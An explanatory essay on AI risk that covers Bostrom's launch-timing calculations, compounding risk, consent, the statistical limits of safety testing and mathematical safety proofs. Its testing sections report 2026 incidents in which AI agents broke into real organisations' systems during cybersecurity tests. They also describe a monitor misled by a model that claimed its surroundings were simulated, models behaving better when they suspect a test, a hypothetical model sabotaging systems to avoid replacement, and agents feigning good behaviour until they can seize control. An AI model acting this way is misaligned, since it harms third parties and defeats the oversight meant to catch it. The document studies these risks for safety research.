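About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 16 months at most, compared with over ten million years in Bostrom's earlier calculation. Reducing it from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would justify a delay of less than seven years. If AI could prevent only half of the deaths, these maximum delays would double.

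Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance speed against safety. His 2026 paper works out that balance for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

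Bostrom then allows the launch to be delayed while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows his results, assuming every year of life has equal value.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

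Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens many of the waits, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be better shortens them. Bostrom includes both, along with a mild preference against gambling with one's life, and finds that if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best policy is to wait 8.4 years before launching. The chance that the launch would kill everyone would then still be about 21 per cent.

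The waits are short partly because Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, 2.5 per cent of people would die in the first year, more than three times the real figure. The real figure is lower because most people alive today are young and will probably die decades from now.

This makes a large difference. In the simplest version of the model, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

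(m − 1/1,400) / (m + s),

where m is the yearly chance of death before launch and s is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. For a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, s is about 0.105. Bostrom's value of 0.025 for m means launching at a risk of 18.6 per cent, after eight months. Using the actual death rate, 0.0075, means launching at about 6 per cent, after 11 years. That is a little too long, since the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age, but even a steady 1 per cent would give a wait of more than eight years.

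Bostrom also considers when a pause would help most. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the system to study, then slow down as they use up the easier ideas. In one scenario, a system is ready now with a 20 per cent risk. The risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly afterwards. The best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two faster periods. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards superintelligence and pausing briefly before deploying it, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

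The best launch date differs from person to person. Elderly, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so on Bostrom's assumptions they should generally prefer an earlier one. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would push it back, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely one is.

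The paper drew strong criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have required earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. A 5 per cent chance of 1,400 more years is worth 70 years on average, so by this reasoning a medieval generation with 40 years left should have accepted a 95 per cent chance of extinction to get it. People alive today would have had no say in that choice and would probably never have existed. Defenders answered that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and others already alive.

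Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is the right one, and he says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the copy he posted on a forum, he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because nobody knows how much superintelligence would lengthen lives or how likely it is to kill everyone.

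### Risks that repeat

Most of these calculations treat the danger as a single event, such as the launch of one system. But several developers release new systems every year, and each release could carry its own risk. The chance of surviving all of them is the product

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …,

where each r is the chance that one round ends in catastrophe, given that humanity survived the earlier rounds. If every round has a 1 per cent risk, the chance of survival falls to one half after 69 rounds and to 1 per cent after about 460. If five developers each released two such systems a year, humanity would reach even odds in about seven years.

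A series of AI releases can carry no more existential risk than the first release alone. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an approach to building AI is fatal, and that if it is, the first system built that way would kill everyone. If the first system does no harm, later systems of the same kind are safe, and the total risk stays at 1 per cent. But more capable systems could fail in new ways, so a good safety record with weaker ones offers only limited reassurance.

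Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. To have a lasting chance of survival, humanity needs the risks to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every round, the sum is 2 per cent and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent. If the risk in round n is 1 per cent divided by n, it shrinks towards zero but the sum still grows without limit. The chance of survival then also falls towards zero, but so slowly that it is still about 87 per cent after a million rounds. For the next few centuries, the size of the risks matters much more than whether their infinite sum is finite.

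In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, and only then decide what to do with its long future. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI as the largest source of risk.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that a high estimate of present risk can weaken the longtermist case. Suppose that the risk is one in six in every century and that each century humanity survives has the same value. On average, humanity would then get five centuries' worth of value. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six, and lowering that risk by one percentage point would add only about six years' worth. The gain is small because a later catastrophe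 would probably destroy whatever the present generation saved.

Longtermists can avoid this result if the present is an unusually dangerous period and the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting such a fall are weak. A longtermist could reply that even a small chance of it is enough. If there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity will become secure for a billion years, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 100,000 years to humanity's expected future. But this reply depends on a small probability of an enormous benefit, and many people distrust such arguments.

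### Risk without consent

All of these calculations add up gains and losses as if one person faced them. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, bears the risk and gets the benefit, whereas a few companies or governments would decide whether to build superintelligence and everyone would bear the risk. A surgeon who operated without asking would wrong the patient even if the odds were good. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that its analysis leaves the choice to a utilitarian planner and ignores the patient's preferences. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it.

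The strict version of the objection rules out too much. Governments allow cars on the road without asking every pedestrian, and if AI needed everyone's agreement, any one of eight billion people could forbid it. A weaker version requires a fair process for deciding, a share of the benefits for those exposed to the risk, and compensation if things go wrong. Governments could provide the first two for AI, but nobody could compensate anyone for extinction, and that is a reason to demand broader agreement for AI than for ordinary technologies.

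Defenders of speed reply that delay also imposes deaths without consent. If a government held back a safe cure for ageing, the people who died waiting could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. Their complaint is weaker when the cure might kill everyone else. A dying patient has a strong claim to try an experimental drug, but not one with a 5 per cent chance of poisoning the whole town, even if it could cure many other patients there. Most people also think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, though this matters less to consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

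The consent objection implies that a developer's private estimate that a risk is below the cut-off would not be enough to justify imposing it, but it does not specify a cut-off. Developers may also choose a higher cut-off than the public would. Binder finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

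## What testing can and cannot show

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if people can tell whether a system meets it. The most direct way to find out is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works well for moderate risks, but confirming the tiny probabilities that regulators demand for rare catastrophes usually takes far more trials than anyone can run.

### How much a clean record proves

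Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p needs so many clean trials that a system with a rate of p or worse would manage them less than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

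To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials with no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with failure rate p passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this falls to 0.05 at about n = 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total.

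Confirming that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand units running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) made the same point with a slightly different target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A flight-control program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

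Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should expect of a program that has already run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running another thousand without one, a 9 per cent chance of running another ten thousand and a 0.1 per cent chance of running another million. To be 95 per cent sure that it will run for the next year without failing, the observer would need to have seen it run for 19 years without a failure.

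People who start with good reasons to trust a program can end up more confident than this, but very little of their confidence comes from the testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer has to more or less believe the program will run that long before testing begins. Whether that belief is justified depends on how well people understand the design.

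Clean records already influence judgements about AI. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage (METR, 2026). METR said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By the formula above, if a few clean weeks were the only evidence, there would be an even chance that the next few would also be clean.

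### Debugging and back-up versions

Developers also fix the faults that testing reveals, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on, but the returns diminish quickly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the ones that remain seldom cause any. In a study they cite of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

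Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program in which removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure on a given input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about a one in 100 million chance of failure per hour. But if the failures are not independent, the hourly chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed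 together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

No practical amount of testing can show that joint failures between versions of a system are rare enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as if they failed independently, yet testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

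Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and found that their main conclusion still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the automatic check could recognise a wrong answer. The limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on what else people know about it, and they rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed one.

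### Driverless cars

Statistical testing has worked for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

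Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven far enough to make such comparisons. A paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads. By September 2025 the company had driven 127 million miles and reported a reduction of about 90 per cent.

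Even 127 million miles is too few to reveal much about death rates. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one in four chance of having none. The argument that Waymo's cars kill fewer people depends on the reasonable assumption that cars causing far fewer serious injuries will also cause fewer deaths.

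Several features of driving make this evidence good. Crashes are frequent enough to count, and human drivers provide a benchmark. The worst crash kills a handful of people, so a company can learn from it and keep operating. A crash in Phoenix does not make one in San Francisco much more likely. Roads change slowly, so last year's safety record is a fair guide to next year's. Waymo updates its software, so its record combines different versions, but a bad update would probably show up as extra minor crashes before it killed many people.

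### Why the method transfers badly to AI catastrophes

Running time is not the main obstacle to testing AI, because a million copies of a model running at once would accumulate three billion hours in 125 days. If dangerous failures occurred at random in each copy, as bearing failures do in engines, a developer could confirm aviation's limit in that time.

But all the copies have the same weights and tend to react in the same way to the same circumstances. That makes them less independent than the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which had different authors. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer's computers only if it had both the administrator's password and a reason to expect that the developer would soon replace it. If no copy has ever been in that situation, three billion hours without an incident include no test of whether the model would commit sabotage. When the situation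 does arise, thousands of copies may face it on the same day.

Developers also replace their models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini considered how far a method's past successes support trust in the next product made with it. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer had made ten safe models, the chance that its eleventh was unsafe would therefore be 1 in 12. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A new AI model is usually more capable than its predecessors, which weakens the resemblance further.

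Finally, nobody can estimate the rate of an unrecoverable catastrophe from repeated observations, so testers have to study smaller failures and argue that they indicate something about large ones. Waymo extrapolates in this way from injuries to deaths, which are closely related because the same collision can cause either. It takes a much larger extrapolation to get from a model that cheats on a programming task to one that seizes control of a data centre.

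### Counting real failures

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached real systems. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

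Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2 in 100,000. With so few incidents, a standard 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 6 in 100,000. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same organisation. Counting runs instead of incidents gives about 4 in 100,000, but those four runs were hardly independent, so an interval calculated from six events would be too narrow.

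The denominator is just as uncertain. It includes every run that could have obtained internet access, even those where the model never went online and so could not have broken into anything there. The rate among runs that did go online must therefore be higher, perhaps much higher.

In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a rate of about 1 in 120 million, more than 2,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate would be lower because most of the additional transcripts recorded situations in which this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible, not because Claude's behaviour had changed.

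*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per run, Anthropic's July review | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
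| Affected runs, Anthropic's July review | 6 in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents per transcript, Anthropic's wider scan | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Affected runs, AISI | 10 in 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Affected runs of Claude Mythos 5, AISI | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

AISI's overall rate is about 8 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 4 to 15 per cent, but this assumes the runs were independent, and they were not, because some agents left material online that later agents found and used. AISI also allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out the most the models could do. Neither AISI's rate nor Anthropic's can be applied to ordinary use, where those filters are on.

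The exercise also shows that a small number of clean runs is weak evidence of safety. Nine of the ten affected runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, their combined failure rate could be as high as 7 per cent. If each had about nine runs, a model with a 28 per cent failure rate would still have a 5 per cent chance of a clean record.

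All these calculations assume that testers notice every failure. The first organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic's first search missed one. If a check catches only a fraction d of failures, a clean record of n trials supports a limit of 3/(d × n) instead of 3/n, so a check that catches one failure in ten raises the limit tenfold. Anthropic later tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

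### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A chatbot that passes 10,000 test questions may receive a billion real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to use small tests to predict behaviour at that larger scale. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous answer the next. The researchers call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most questions but much higher for a few, so a larger set of questions is likely to include riskier ones.

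Researchers measure these elicitation probabilities for a modest number of questions and track how the highest one rises as the set grows. They can calculate the probability of a particular dangerous sentence directly from the model, even if it is far too small for the sentence to appear in a test. They then forecast the highest probability for larger sets using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The theory suggests that −ln p, where p is the highest elicitation probability, should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

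In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a billion (1 in 10^9) chance of producing a recipe for a poison, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million (1 in 10^6) chance. Asking ten times as many questions has cut the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will fall to 4, then to about 2.7, then to about 1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 60. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would be unlikely to see the recipe, but a developer could predict that some user would.

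Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking choices, across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. This is a real improvement on simple counting, but the forecast relies on users asking the same sorts of questions as the testers, in the same proportions. An attacker searching for the worst question can find it much sooner than random sampling would. Someone must also name the behaviour in advance, so the method cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

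The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has studied a narrower version of the problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often very small language models produce a particular word fragment on random inputs. They ran about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose fragments with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these fragments to appear even once.

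Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects the estimate for how unusual those inputs are. Activation extrapolation uses the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the output. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. That is slightly disappointing, because importance sampling works only if the search can find a bad input. The search would fail if a model misbehaved only on seeing a password or a proof that the testers cannot produce. An approach based on the model's internal workings might still succeed, which is why the center pursued it. However, these experiments covered only outputs one word fragment long from tiny models, not the long sequences of actions that could lead to a catastrophe.

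### Models that recognise tests

AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly judge which was more likely to be the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

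Those models had been asked whether they were being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model said unprompted that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts. Such counts are probably too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests the model had been behaving better partly because it thought it was being tested.

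Awareness of being tested can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers often cannot tell which has happened. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of the 2026 Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real, or they might have wrongly concluded that the real targets were simulated, as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet. Anthropic says it is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation.

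The effect on the rule of three depends on how often a test fools the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, and it mistakes a fraction f of the tests for reality. Only those tests count as trials, so the limit supported by n clean tests becomes 3/(f × d × n), where d is again the fraction of failures that the testers would catch. With 30,000 clean tests, the naive limit is 1 in 10,000. If the model mistakes a tenth of the tests for reality and the testers would catch half of its failures, the limit is 1 in 500. If it recognises every test, the clean results set no limit on how often it will misbehave in real use.

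### Can anyone test a capable planner safely?

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that for some future systems no test can be both safe and valid, however well designed. They are concerned with agents that plan over long periods to maximise a reward. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could secure more reward by taking control of whatever determines it and stopping people from interfering. Giving the agent a real opportunity to do this would show whether it would, but the test itself might then cause a catastrophe. If testers offer only a fake opportunity, a capable agent may recognise that it is fake and behave well until it gets a better chance. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

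Testers could fake an opportunity to rebel, but this works only while the agent cannot tell the fake from a real one. Present models do make mistakes about whether they are in a test, and Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for a test. Fakes could also be useful in deployment while they remain convincing, since an agent that knew most of its chances to rebel were traps might never take one. A tester can write a false email from a company's chief executive, but cannot easily fake months of news or a convincing copy of the whole internet. Connecting the test to the real internet would make it more realistic, but would also bring back the danger of real harm.

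The incidents of 2026 show this trade-off. AISI chose realism, and its agents acted against real people. Anthropic meant to seal off its tests but failed to, and four incidents followed. Its usual audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Both organisations have since tightened their controls, and AISI hopes to keep much of the realism while restricting what agents can reach. That plan is sensible for the models of 2026, because testers could contain the damage when something went wrong, as AISI did when it ended all its runs within about an hour of the first alarm.

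Another reply is to test weaker systems, whose failures people can survive, and work upwards in small steps, roughly as engineers do with new aircraft. This would work if dangerous tendencies appeared gradually and before the ability to act on them. But an agent that behaves well only because it could not succeed at anything worse would pass every step until it became capable enough, so its earlier record would be misleading. Nobody knows whether real systems will develop this way. Cohen and colleagues' argument also applies only to agents that have learned to pursue reward over long periods, and critics can reasonably doubt that today's language models are such agents.

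If the argument is right, then above some level of capability, good behaviour in tests cannot support a safety claim without other kinds of evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works inside. The argument does not establish where that level is, and a developer cannot safely find it by testing increasingly capable agents until one escapes.

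## Proving safety mathematically

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Mathematicians know that the sum of two odd numbers is always even without checking every pair, because each odd number is an even number plus 1, and the two extra 1s add up to 2, which is even. Some researchers hope to establish the safety of AI systems in the same way. A proof that covered every situation would cover the rare ones that testers never see, and it would hold whether or not the system could recognise a test.

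*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan. It uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that would prove a numerical limit on an AI system's chance of causing harm. David Dalrymple was then working for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

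### World model, specification and verifier

Each proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof or bound that the system meets its specification, given the world model.

In use, the AI system proposes an action, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in every situation. The verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow and checks this against the specification. If it can prove that the result is acceptable, the action goes ahead; otherwise, a simpler back-up controller takes over. A monitor then watches events and disables the AI system if something happens that the world model did not allow. Nobody has to understand how the AI system chose its action, so the system can be an opaque neural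 network.

In the paper's notation, a world model m takes a state of the world and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. One distribution is enough when people know the odds, as with dice, but a set also covers cases where the odds are unknown, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ gives each policy π a score between 0 and 1, such as its probability of avoiding harm, and the verifier calculates ψ(π, m) or a bound on it. The system qualifies if the score falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would like the public to decide how much risk that range allows.

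### A worked example

Suppose an AI system controls a vaccine refrigerator that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. It decides once a minute whether to run the cooler, perhaps to save electricity. The numbers here are invented.

The world model has three assumptions. With the cooler on, the temperature falls by between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees a minute. With the cooler off, it rises by between 0 and 0.3 degrees. The thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees. The specification covers one day, or 1,440 minutes:

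P(2 ≤ temperature ≤ 8 at every minute of the day) ≥ 1 − 1/5,000.

A simple gate between the AI system and the cooler turns the cooler on if the thermometer shows 7 or more, turns it off at 3 or less, and otherwise lets the AI system choose.

| Thermometer | Cooler | True temperature now | A minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | On | 6.8 to 8 | 6.3 to 7.9 |
| Between 3 and 7 | The AI system's choice | 2.8 to 7.2 | 2.3 to 7.5 |
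| 3 or less | Off | 2 to 3.2 | 2 to 3.5 |

Every range in the last column lies between 2 and 8, so if the temperature starts in range, it is in range after one minute, and by the same reasoning after two, and so on. This is true whatever the AI system chooses, even if it is trying to spoil the vaccines.

Real equipment sometimes breaks. Suppose there is at most a 1 in 10 million chance each minute that the refrigerator departs from the world model, for instance because the compressor fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this situation. If the chance of a departure is at most ε per step, the system meets its specification for n steps with probability at least

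(1 − ε)^n.

The chance of failure over a day is at most 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,440, or about 1 in 7,000, so the refrigerator meets the specification. The limit rises to about 5 per cent over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes a new check. That would help here if the check could detect a worn compressor.

The figure of 1 in 10 million cannot come from a proof. Somebody has to estimate it from the records of real compressors, which is hard because failures are rare.

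### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
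| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already accept | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Tests that vary at random within a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
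| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI builds from parts people have audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for safety in general | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | That search, aimed first at the likeliest failures |
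| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Levels 6 and 7 would reach complete coverage if run for long enough, but a tester who stops early cannot tell how much is left. Level 8 provides that information. At level 9, the true probability of failure, given the world model, is no higher than the proven upper bound, which can be zero.

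A strong verifier does not make up for a weak world model. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator can be correct even if the simulator is badly wrong. With a level 3 world model, the proof is only as trustworthy as the experts' audit of that model. Even a level 4 world model leaves gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells as well as physical law.

The level of a specification determines what the guarantee covers. Specifications at levels 1 and 2 contain no formal statement to prove. A proof based on a level 3 specification applies only to the properties someone wrote down, and one based on a level 4 specification fails if the neural network does not recognise an injured person as injured. The refrigerator has a level 3 specification, a world model that could reach level 3 if experts audited it, and a level 10 proof, because the whole argument fits in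 a small table.

### How a proof enters the total risk

Let p be the proven limit on the probability of failure. Harm can still occur if the world model is wrong, if the specification leaves out a kind of harm, or if the real system differs from the one in the proof, perhaps through a programming error. If none of these is the case, the chance of harm is at most p. So

P(harm) ≤ p + P(wrong world model) + P(wrong specification) + P(wrong implementation).

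As with the footbridge, possible mistakes in the analysis can matter far more than the calculated risk. If p is one in a billion but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model is wrong, the upper limit on the total risk is about 1 per cent, even if everything else is perfect. A stronger proof that lowered p to one in a trillion would barely change that limit. The true risk may be lower. If only one in ten errors in the world model would lead to harm, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent.

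A capable AI system can make such errors more dangerous, because it searches for good plans and a mistaken model can make a bad plan look good. Suppose a world model wrongly passes one plan in 10,000 as safe. A plan chosen at random is unlikely to be one of these, but an AI system that searches a million plans for the most profitable will find about a hundred of them, and they may be the most profitable because they skip a costly precaution. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for specifications, where a rough measure of harm may work well until a powerful system starts optimising against it.

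They also expect guarantees to take less work over time, since developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems. But those systems would also share any mistake in the model or specification. A hazard missing from the shared world model would undermine every proof at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The proof is still valuable because without it, the AI system's behaviour would be another unknown, and probably the largest for a frontier model. The doubts that remain after a proof are about written assumptions, which a regulator can read and dispute.

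### Is proof the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They combine this with the fact that computers have a finite number of states to conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find.

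The theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and the shortest one could be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. A possible violation of a property may also be harmless in practice because it is so unlikely. Nobody can prove that a burglar will never guess a 40-digit code, but each guess has a 1 in 10^40 chance of succeeding.

Tegmark and Omohundro's better argument is that an intelligent adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs, but it cannot prove a falsehood. Proofs are far easier to check than to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they did not trust. They would still need empirical evidence that the proof's assumptions about chips, sensors and people were true.

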